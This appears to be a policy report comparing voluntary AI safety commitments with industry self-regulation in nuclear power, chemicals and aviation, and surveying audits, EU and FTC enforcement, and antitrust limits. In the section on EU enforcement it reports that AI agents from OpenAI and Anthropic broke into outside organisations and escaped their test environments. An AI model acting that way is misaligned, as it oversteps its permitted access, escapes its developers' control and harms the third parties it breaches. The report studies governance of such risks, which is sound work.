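| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | Signed, framework published |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | Signed, framework published |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | Signed, framework published |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | Signed, no framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | Not signed |
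| xAI | F (0.65) | D | Signed, framework published |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | Not signed |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | Signed, no framework |

The three companies at the top also had the three highest scores among the White House signatories, and were the only three of the nine to have filed a report under the G7's voluntary system. Among the rest, whether a company signed in Seoul is a poor guide to its score. Alibaba, which didn't sign, scored about the same as Z.ai and higher than xAI and Mistral, all of which did. Without the top three, the Seoul signatories average 0.80 and the two non-signatories 0.67, a small difference between very small groups.

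These grades reflect more than kept commitments, because the index also covers matters outside any shared code, such as military work. The experts attributed much of Z.ai's and Alibaba's grades to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own initiative.

Companies can also raise their score on the index by answering the institute's survey, since answering is one of the indicators. The five highest-ranked companies are the five that answered, and their answers gave the experts evidence that the other four companies didn't supply. Careful companies may be more willing to reply, but the ranking doesn't show how much of the gap comes from that. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also notes that several of the experts are known for their serious concerns about advanced AI, so their grades may be harsher than those of a more mixed panel.

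Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-source work, and said that businesses using its open-weight models can add the safety controls that suit them. That is a fair objection to a low grade for controls on a finished product, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has published no framework. Meta published one in 2025 while still releasing open-weight models.

### Promises that the leaders have rewritten

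The leading firms' better scores don't mean they have kept every promise. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, claims that in the past two years the top three developers have all retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them. The paper uses this claim to argue for a binding federal law, so the companies' own documents are a better test of it. The Future of Life Institute more specifically alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous levels. Anthropic clearly did so in February 2026, when it replaced its promise to pause, but the cases of OpenAI and Google are less clear.

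OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked four dangers: cyberattacks, persuasion, models that act on their own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The second version, from April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle it through other policies, such as its rules for users.

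The promise to hold back dangerous models remained in the second version. In passages that METR quotes, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model that reaches its "High" level of capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. For models that reach the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development.

However, the second version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions narrow the exception, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them. The Future of Life Institute also objects that OpenAI's leaders can override its internal safety advisory group.

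In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause deployment or development, or take additional precautions, if a model reached a warning level before protections were ready. The second version, from February 2025, added that Google's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations in the field adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI's exception, this condition didn't require Google to keep its safeguards stronger than its rivals'.

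In other respects, Google's framework has become stronger. The third version, from September 2025, covers manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend). METR found that it still includes conditions for halting both deployment and development. It is reasonable to say that Google and OpenAI weakened their promises, but not that either company dropped them.

In August 2025, TIME reported that sixty British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 but published the document describing the model's safety tests only about three weeks later. The company had called the first release experimental, and it said it was honouring its public commitments. The Seoul text requires companies to assess risks before deployment but sets no deadline for publishing the results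 of each assessment, so the delay is easier to criticise as poor transparency than as a clear breach.

These changes are visible because the companies published their promises. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, which outsiders can compare line by line. Mistral and Z.ai never published a safety framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether either has weakened one. Counting retreats would therefore make the leading firms look worse than companies that promised less or never published the framework they had promised.

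## What voluntary programmes in other industries achieved

The oldest shared AI commitments date from 2023, which is too recent to show how a voluntary code fares over decades. Other industries have run voluntary safety programmes for much longer, and the share of companies taking part has varied widely. Every American company that runs a nuclear power station joined one such programme, while fewer than a tenth of American chemical firms belonged to another in its first full year.

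### A nuclear institute that every operator joined

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the chief executives of American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, they incorporated it before the presidential commission on the accident published its final report. They thought they could work better together than separately, both in dealing with regulators and in improving their plants.

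The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* lists 27 members and describes their membership as continuous. Companies that own part of a plant without running it are associate members, and some suppliers and foreign utilities also take part.

INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff on loan from other utilities, and gives the plant a numerical grade. Between visits it monitors data on everything from single components to the number of incidents, as its executive Jeff Place explained in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). Operators can compare their own reactors with one another and with the rest of the industry.

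The inspection reports are confidential, but chief executives see one another's grades at a conference. If a plant doesn't improve, INPO takes the matter to the company's board. Slides from CSIS list leadership changes and even a plant shutdown among the possible results. INPO can also go to the regulator, the NRC. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a case in which INPO got a plant owner's two top executives dismissed by leaking damning information to the NRC.

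Insurance adds a financial penalty. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the operators, sells policies only to INPO members and uses INPO's inspections in setting premiums. An operator that left INPO would lose that cover, and a new operator has to join to get it, so membership is voluntary only in a narrow sense.

Although INPO had full membership, some members challenged it during its first five years, according to the CSIS slides. Senior executives reviewed the organisation and responded by giving it more authority.

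American reactors have since become much more reliable. They produced about 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 88 per cent in 2000 and 91 per cent in 2010, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Output is partly a measure of safety, because faults cause unplanned shutdowns. No American power reactor has had another accident as serious as Three Mile Island, but such accidents are too rare for this to prove much. If one happened on average every 4,000 years of reactor operation, the industry would still have had about a one-in-three chance of avoiding any in the roughly 4,500 reactor-years since.

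INPO's contribution to the improvement is hard to isolate. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident. Later, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and larger companies bought reactors. Davis and Wolfram, in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), associated those changes with a 10 per cent rise in reactors' operating performance. Because every American operator joined INPO, there is also no domestic group of non-members for comparison.

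INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the damage developing.

Trout nevertheless considers INPO an unusually effective case of self-regulation, but stresses the government's role in it. The NRC can revoke a licence if peer pressure fails, and some scholars think the industry keeps policing itself only because it fears stricter regulation. INPO is therefore good evidence for covering every company that could cause a disaster, but only when those companies can't easily refuse or leave.

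### A chemical code without penalties

The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, had a similar origin but much weaker powers. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and most people didn't distinguish between companies. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, adopted Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

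Members accepted ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have certain procedures but set no limits on pollution. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it chose the amount and might comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed itself once a year and sent the association the results, signed by its chief executive. More than eight years after the programme began, an association board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

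*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members cleaned up faster than other firms. It used government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of those firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, a fairly harmless solvent. They estimated what a facility of a given size would normally emit in its part of the industry, and measured how far each facility was above or below that level. A firm counted as improving if its facilities' emissions fell relative to those of similar facilities.

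Responsible Care members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 a year on the study's scale, or about a ninth of the standard deviation in firms' yearly improvement. With controls for permanent differences between firms, the estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant. The study is therefore good reason to doubt that Responsible Care helped members reduce their emissions faster, but only weak evidence that it slowed them down.

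King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. The next table combines their estimates to show how much the yearly rate of reduction in toxic emissions changed from 1990, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | +10.8 | +1.7 |
| Firms, controlling for permanent differences | +11.9 | +1.1 |
| Facilities | +13.1 | +5.7 |
| Facilities, controlling for permanent differences | +19.3 | +10.7 |

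The researchers concluded that members were improving no faster than before. This fits the firm-level figures, but members' facilities did improve faster than before, though they sped up less than other facilities. The researchers suggest the programme may have helped by drawing public attention to the companies outside it. Another possibility is that members reported their emissions more accurately in the early years, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

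King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties. A company with a poor record could join, benefit from the programme's reputation and change very little, and outsiders would find it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones. Dirtier firms were more likely to be members. Organisers of a safety code should want such firms to join, and making the code a condition of trade association membership helped bring them in. But firms that joined after 1990 showed no significant change in performance afterwards, which suggests that a longer list of AI signatories may not reduce risk by itself.

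The programme was meant to reduce accidents as well as emissions. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), estimated that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents at chemical plants by about two-thirds. Companies might have taken the safety codes more seriously because a company usually pays much of the cost of an explosion at its own plant, while its neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. If so, AI developers may keep promises that protect their own systems, such as securing model parameters, more reliably than promises that mainly protect other people.

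The trade association, by then the American Chemistry Council, later strengthened the programme. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a single management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). It then required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. King wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his study had played a direct role in improving the programme.

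Certification made it harder for companies to join and do nothing. But an auditor who certifies a management system checks that a company has suitable procedures and follows them, and a company can do both without polluting less. King and Lenox's study ends in 1996, so it can't show whether certification closed the gap between members and other firms.

Strict requirements can also discourage companies from joining, and Nash points out that a chemical firm can get many of the benefits of a trade association's lobbying without being a member. Organisers who add audits may therefore get better compliance from fewer companies, unless members receive something that outsiders can't.

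### What airlines share

Airlines, like AI developers but unlike nuclear power operators, compete for the same customers. The Conversation's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (2025) attributes much of their safety record to keeping safety out of that competition. Airlines, unions and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pool data on incidents and look for dangers before they cause a crash. The FAA's *Air Carrier Roundtable Readout* mentions two regular forums for this work, InfoShare and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which brings together government and industry. At the meeting the readout describes, associations represented regional and cargo airlines as well as the large passenger carriers.

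The FAA reports that the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83 per cent in the safety team's first decade, from 1998 to 2008. The team's work doesn't account for all of that drop, because aircraft, training and mandatory rules also improved.

Wide membership helps when the aim is to spot rare problems. Suppose a dangerous fault appears once in a million flights. An airline that makes 100,000 flights a year will see it about once a decade and may treat it as a freak event. Ten such airlines that pool their records will see it about once a year. A small or late member adds useful information from its first day, even if it can't afford new safety equipment.

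Individual pilots can contribute to voluntary safety programmes too. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, an amateur pilot recalls flying through a corner of restricted airspace after another radio call blocked part of the controller's instruction. He reported the mistake confidentially to a system that NASA runs for the FAA. Pilots who report promptly can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. The scheme can cover the smallest participants because reporting takes little effort and benefits the pilot who reports.

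The AI industry's Frontier Model Forum has begun similar work among its members. It warns against confusing regular information-sharing with reporting that carries different obligations. The distinction matters for coverage because a small developer might share a near miss with other companies but stay out of a programme where the same report could count against it in an audit.

Sharing data doesn't replace independent checks. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the aircraft, and *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that commercial pressure overrode safety concerns within the company. The case suggests that a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own product, as most AI developers still are. It isn't evidence against voluntary programmes as such, because the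 certification was part of a mandatory system.

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, by the Oxford researchers Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), draws four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power. It concludes that voluntary programmes can do important work in AI because they use the leading companies' expertise and money. It makes five recommendations for AI industry bodies and two for national regulators. It addresses the industry recommendations to both the Frontier Model Forum, which has a handful of large developers as members, and the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which began with more than 200 organisations. This implies a role for both narrow and broad membership.

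Simpson and colleagues' choice of cases favours that conclusion, because they chose two industries in which, as they put it, industry bodies had been key to improving safety. They did not include the chemical industry, where a large programme with detailed codes did little to speed up its members' reductions in pollution.

### Whether AI developers resemble reactor operators

Researchers who draw lessons for domestic AI safety rules from nuclear power and similar industries tend to be optimistic, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the most encouraging precedent, but it had the advantage of few members, all of which needed a licence, didn't compete across borders, and were hurt by an accident at any one plant.

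Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American companies at the AI frontier, far fewer than INPO's 27 members. But an AI version of INPO could easily miss a small company that modifies an open-weight model, whereas building a reactor takes years and is impossible to hide.

American AI developers need no licence to operate. When INPO threatens to report a plant to the NRC, the operator knows the NRC can shut the plant down. No American agency has comparable power over AI developers. In that respect, the AI commitments look much more like Responsible Care than INPO. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes the result of voluntary AI governance as "a floor that binds only the signatories".

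Competition is a less clear-cut difference. In 1979 most American utilities had regional monopolies and regulated prices, so an operator lost nothing by teaching another how to prevent a fault. AI developers sell similar products to the same customers around the world, and sharing a safety technique may reveal how a company trains its models. Yet INPO survived when almost half of American reactors passed to companies that sold power in competitive markets, and airlines share safety data even though they compete. Competition seems to make cooperation harder but not impossible, particularly if companies can share information about accidents without revealing the design of their products.

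INPO's members also had no foreign rivals that could take their customers while they spent money on safety. But an accident in one country could still hurt operators in others. The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 strengthened anti-nuclear movements in Germany and Switzerland, and in 1989 operators from around the world formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which, like INPO, reviews its members' plants. American and Chinese AI developers have a similar reason to worry about one another's accidents, but a much stronger reason than nuclear operators to keep secrets.

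Whether an accident at one AI developer would hurt the others depends on what customers do next. Suppose that six developers each earn $10 billion a year and that a disaster at one of them drives 10 per cent of every company's customers away from AI. Each of the other five loses $1 billion. If a third of the first company's remaining customers switch to those five, each wins back $0.6 billion and is still worse off, so it has a reason to police its rivals. But if two-thirds switch, each gains $1.2 billion, which is more than it lost.

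Trout expects the shared damage to dominate in a catastrophe, which could turn the public against AI for a generation. He has an interest in that view, because he proposes an insurance mandate and works for a company that insures AI risks. The view is still plausible for a disaster on the scale of Three Mile Island, but less so for smaller failures, after which customers might just change supplier.

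Even a shared financial interest may not be enough to make companies inspect one another. In 1975 Congress required reactor operators to help pay for major accidents at one another's plants, yet they founded INPO only after Three Mile Island. AI developers have had warnings too, including the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but these have not yet led them to inspect one another. The six signatories of the White House accord have agreed to meet regularly, and those meetings could become something like INPO's conference of chief executives. But the accord, as reported, doesn't require them to share their auditors' findings with one another.

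## How compliance is checked and enforced under each design

No American agency can shut down an AI developer, so a voluntary code has to rely on weaker pressures, such as embarrassment or lost business, or on enforcement through an existing law. Which of these will work depends partly on how many companies have signed.

### Scores, auditors and peers

Publishing scores, as Wang and colleagues did for the White House signatories, is the cheapest way to check compliance. It works only if the promises are precise enough to score and the company cares what its customers, staff or government think of a bad result.

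Scoring companies' compliance works well for six or twenty companies, because readers have heard of most of them. Scoring hundreds takes more work without attracting more public attention. Two people who each mark 16 companies on 30 indicators make 960 judgements in total, which takes 240 hours of work at an assumed 15 minutes each. Marking 200 companies would take 3,000 hours, and few newspapers would notice if the company in 150th place stopped testing its models.

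An auditor can examine what a company keeps private, but needs access, technical skill and the freedom to report bad news. METR has six people inside Anthropic. At that rate, six companies would need 36 evaluators, 20 would need 120 and 200 would need 1,200, so permanent access suits only the leading firms. The organisers of a code with many signatories could audit a random tenth of them each year. A company that broke its promises would then have a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of avoiding an audit for five years.

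A board committee can press managers to fix the problems an auditor finds, at little extra cost to a large company. But the committee needs directors who are independent of those managers, and a start-up run by its founders may not have any.

Companies are most likely to notice a peer's broken promise when the group has only six members. They can punish it only if they can take away something the company wants. Nuclear operators risked losing their insurance, while chemical firms kept the benefits of Responsible Care however little they did. Expelling a company from a group of six would also remove a sixth of its members, so the other five might prefer to overlook a breach. A group of twenty would lose less by expelling one. In a group of hundreds, members no longer know what the others are doing, and the organisers have to employ people to find out.

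### Customers and insurers

A government department or a bank could refuse to buy from any developer without a current audit certificate. This suits codes with hundreds of signatories, because each customer checks its own suppliers and a small developer can rarely afford to lose a large contract. It works less well on the leading firms, whose customers have few alternatives, and it misses developers that give their models away.

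Insurers can set conditions too, but Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, doubts that they can manage catastrophic risks. America's private nuclear insurers together offer policies of only $500 million, less than the $750 million to $2 billion that covers a single commercial aircraft, and the government insures losses above that. Cyber insurers failed for decades to reduce their customers' risks, and their recent success came largely from well-known precautions such as prompt software updates. Insurance is therefore more promising as a way to impose basic precautions on many ordinary developers than as a check on the most advanced models.

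A company also has too little reason to insure against damage it could never pay for. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $100 million. An insurer that sold it a $500 million policy would expect to lose only $500,000 a year.

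### The accord's auditors and deadlines

Under the White House accord of 2026, each company hires its own auditor. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord doesn't define independence, set qualifications for auditors or give the government any part in approving them.

Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that it matters who picks the auditor. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. The auditors' reports became more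 truthful, and the factories polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't isolate the effect of who picks the auditor. The accord's signatories could copy the whole arrangement by paying into a common fund and letting an outside body assign the auditors and have some of their work repeated.

The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. A written warning could make directors take a danger seriously, because they couldn't later claim they didn't know about it. But the accord doesn't specify what the committee must do about a serious finding. Nobody has to publish the report either, so the government and the public may learn only what the company chooses to tell them.

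Politics may also affect which auditors the companies choose. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that administration officials have distrusted the groups best suited to the work over their perceived ideology. Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, has called outside assessments "pseudoscience". A company that wants to stay on good terms with the White House might therefore prefer a less experienced auditor.

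A company that misses one of the December or January deadlines faces no penalty, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Outsiders could still tell whether it had hired an auditor. The administration's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, may also have a chance to comment when it reports on AI's risks and opportunities. That report is due 120 days after Trump announced the task force on 4 October, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (Crowell & Moring, 2026). The due date is therefore about 1 February 2027, the day after the last deadline, but the task force doesn't have to name companies that fell behind.

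### Optional code, compulsory duties

Providers must meet the AI Act's duties whether or not they sign the EU's voluntary code. The European Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the code. A provider that refuses to sign must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for example by comparing them with the code point by point. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about how it complies.

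The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can require a provider to hand over documents, and each request must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. In extreme cases the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September (quoted in KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

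Under Article 101 of the Act, the maximum fine for a provider of general-purpose models is 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million. For any developer with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is more than seven years' revenue for a start-up that earns €2 million a year. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it is unlikely to demand that much from a small company. It must also take a company's commitments under the code into account, which could reduce a signatory's fine.

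The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq gives the 29th. In one set, the AI Office asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models already on the market. It sent the other to more than thirty companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with it. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients. So officials can check a simple duty, such as publishing a summary, at dozens of companies at once, but judging whether a frontier model is secure takes far more expertise for each model.

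In October the Commission confirmed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into outside organisations. It had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Both companies had signed the code, but this did not spare them an inquiry. A request is not a finding that a company broke the law, and none of these reports mentions a fine.

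The inquiry also raises a legal problem, because the agents escaped during tests and some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Act doesn't apply during testing but does apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). If a court disagreed, the Commission might have little power over testing, when some of the worst accidents have occurred.

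### False promises under American consumer law

The United States has no comparable federal law on AI, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. Under the test that the FTC (2016) restated, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is "material", meaning it would probably affect what they do or buy. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

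Four days after the first White House commitments in July 2023, a law firm's article, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023), argued that the FTC could enforce them. Senior executives had publicly affirmed the promises, and some companies had repeated them on their websites. Some promises were also specific enough to check, such as those to test models for listed risks and report their limitations. Vague wording only partly protects a company, because the FTC considers the overall impression on an ordinary customer.

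The FTC has enforced voluntary promises. It brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor, a scheme for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States, and in 2014 it settled with 14 of them at once. In 2012, Google paid a $22.5 million fine over false privacy assurances to users of Apple's Safari browser, but only because it was already under an FTC order. A company's first offence usually leads to an order to stop, with fines only if it disobeys.

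The requirement that a promise be material may be a greater obstacle. Someone choosing a chatbot to plan a holiday probably doesn't consider whether its developer has set thresholds for biological risk. A hospital or a bank might, especially if the developer mentions its commitments when selling to them. A company can also change its policy openly. After Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had dropped its promise to pause, customers could hardly claim that the old promise still misled them.

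An accident doesn't prove deception either. In a policy statement on AI proposed in July 2026, the FTC acknowledged that a wrong answer from a model is not necessarily deceptive. A company may still deceive customers if it misrepresents how likely wrong answers are (Holland & Knight, 2026). By the same reasoning, a developer whose model hacks a website hasn't deceived customers unless the developer had misled them about the chance of that happening.

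The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it had opened an inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, as Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. The marketing material matters because a deception case compares what a company said with what it did. Also on 14 October, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

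Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October but had announced no formal action by 4 November. An investigation can burden a developer even without a penalty. Anthropic warned potential investors that this one might bring significant expenses and require changes to the design of its models. The inquiry also includes METR, which Anthropic and another company had used to analyse incidents. If evaluators expect legal trouble from such work, fewer may take it on.

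### Why refusing to sign can be safer

Under American deception law, companies can be held only to commitments they have made. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign the 2026 accord, so the FTC can't accuse them of misrepresenting their compliance with it. In the EU, by contrast, companies that refuse to sign face more scrutiny.

| Company's choice | EU code | American voluntary commitment |
|---|---|---|
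| Signs and complies | Must obey the AI Act, but can use the code to show compliance | Little legal risk from the promise |
| Signs and breaks the promise | The Commission can investigate and fine it if it also broke the Act | The FTC or a state can allege deception if the promise misled customers |
| Never signs | Must obey the AI Act and explain its own methods | No promise to enforce |

Even if a company doesn't sign an American commitment, the FTC can act against it for deceptive advertising or for "unfair" practices, which cause consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. But the most cautious legal advice might be to promise little and describe it vaguely, even though a good safety code needs substantial, specific promises.

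California has partly removed this incentive. SB 53 requires covered companies to publish and follow a safety framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A covered company can't avoid the law by publishing nothing, but it writes its own framework and could write a weak one.

### A self-regulator under government supervision

Thomas proposes replacing voluntary commitments among frontier developers with a body modelled on FINRA, which American brokerage firms must join to trade securities. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, whose fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, and it can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules, and members can appeal against its decisions to the SEC and then to the courts.

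For AI, Congress would create a supervising agency and require developers above certain levels of training compute, revenue or research spending to join a new body, which Thomas would build from the Frontier Model Forum. Each member would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. Small changes, such as an update to a test, could take effect immediately, while larger ones would go through public comment and agency approval within months.

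Suppose a member's new model scored above an agreed threshold on a test of biological risk. The company would have to complete further tests before release and improve its safeguards if the results were poor. If it released the model anyway, the body could suspend the model and fine the company. The agency could sue if the body did nothing.

Thomas expects about a dozen members, which would be easier to supervise than FINRA's thousands but would each have much more influence. He admits that companies might capture the body, and wants independent directors and strong protection for whistleblowers. He isn't worried that compliance costs would keep out new competitors, because training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars. That is reasonable for a dozen leading firms, but the costs would matter if Congress later extended membership to start-ups.

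Other proposals keep membership voluntary but reward companies for taking part. Under one, developers that joined a certified private body would gain protection from some lawsuits, but the government could withdraw the whole body's certification after one member's safety lapse. That would give members a reason to police one another, though Thomas objects that the pressure would be weak in specialised bodies with few members. California's SB 813 would instead license outside organisations to verify developers, and developers that took part could gain legal benefits. Thomas thinks this wouldn't stop competition from eroding safety, because a developer could stay out.

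### When rivals agree on limits

American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and the EU has a similar rule. Six developers that agree to use the same biology test are unlikely to face legal trouble. But if they agree not to release any model above a certain capability level for six months, they limit what customers can buy, even if their motive is safety.

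A good motive may not be a defence under antitrust law. An American engineers' association banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that price competition was dangerous because it would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Informal approval from officials doesn't protect companies either, as the Court held in a case against oil companies, *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940). Trump's signature on the accord therefore wouldn't protect its signatories if their regular meetings led to an agreement on the pace of development.

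Starting with a few leading firms would make limits easiest to agree on, but because those firms control so much of the market, their agreement would also look most like a cartel. A code with twenty or more signatories and published rules for joining would look less suspicious, though a large membership wouldn't make an agreed pause legal.

Companies can reduce the antitrust risk by making their promises separately, as the accord's signatories did, but they then lose the mutual threat that can sustain an agreement. They could also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan. Thomas prefers a law, because Congress's support lets FINRA coordinate rivals' conduct without antitrust liability.

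### A model of penalties for broken pledges

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), which predates all of today's codes, compares two ways of using penalties. A regulator could penalise every developer that takes risks, or only those that promised to be careful and broke that promise.

In the model, two developers race for a large prize. Being careful costs money and takes longer. A developer that skips precautions works *s* times as fast but runs a risk *p* of a disaster that wipes out its gains. With *s* = 1.5, and leaving out some small costs and benefits along the way, the average gains per round are as follows.

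| Risk of disaster | Each developer's gain if both are careful | Each developer's gain if both take risks | Gain from taking risks against a careful rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 |
| 50% | 50 | 37.5 | 75 |
| 80% | 50 | 15 | 30 |

At a 20 per cent risk, both developers do better by cutting corners. At 50 per cent, they would both do better if both were careful, but each can gain by cutting corners while the other is careful. At 80 per cent, a developer no longer gains by cutting corners against a careful rival. Individual and shared interests conflict when the risk, *p*, is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), which here is between 33 and 78 per cent.

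In the model, a penalty slows the offender, and a developer that imposes one also loses some speed. Over time, developers copy the strategies that do best. When penalties applied to everyone who took risks, penalties that slowed the offender a lot and the developer imposing them only a little also suppressed risk-taking in the low-risk range, where it is beneficial in the model. A regulator could avoid this by penalising only dangerous projects, but early in a technology's development it may not know which projects are dangerous.

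Han and colleagues found that penalties for broken pledges avoided this problem. When the risk was low, developers that openly refused to sign did best. In the lower part of the conflict range, the most successful developers signed, kept their word and punished partners that cheated. At higher risks, developers were careful without signing anything. The results were similar when an outside institution imposed the penalties.

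In the model, signatories stop being careful when a rival won't sign, so refusing to sign brings no advantage in the conflict range. Anthropic's current policy has a milder version of this condition. Han and colleagues report similar results for a variant in which developers stay careful without an agreement, but they don't explain what would then deter a rival from refusing to sign.

The largest omission is harm to anyone other than the developers. In the first row of the table, two risk-takers together gain 120 per round, while two careful developers gain 100, but each risk-taker has a 20 per cent chance of disaster. If each disaster did the public more than 50 units of harm, measured in the same units, the expected harm would exceed the extra gain, and penalising all risk-taking would no longer look excessive.

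The model also assumes that each developer sees at once when the other breaks a pledge, whereas Gujarat's regulators had trouble learning even how much smoke a factory emitted. Each race has only two developers, with equal resources. Han and colleagues expect the same broad results with more developers, but they don't test that in this paper. Even in the model, a pledge needs an effective penalty, because some developers signed and cheated when punishment was inefficient. The White House accord has no penalty.

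### The three designs compared

The table assumes that organisers use the methods best suited to each design.

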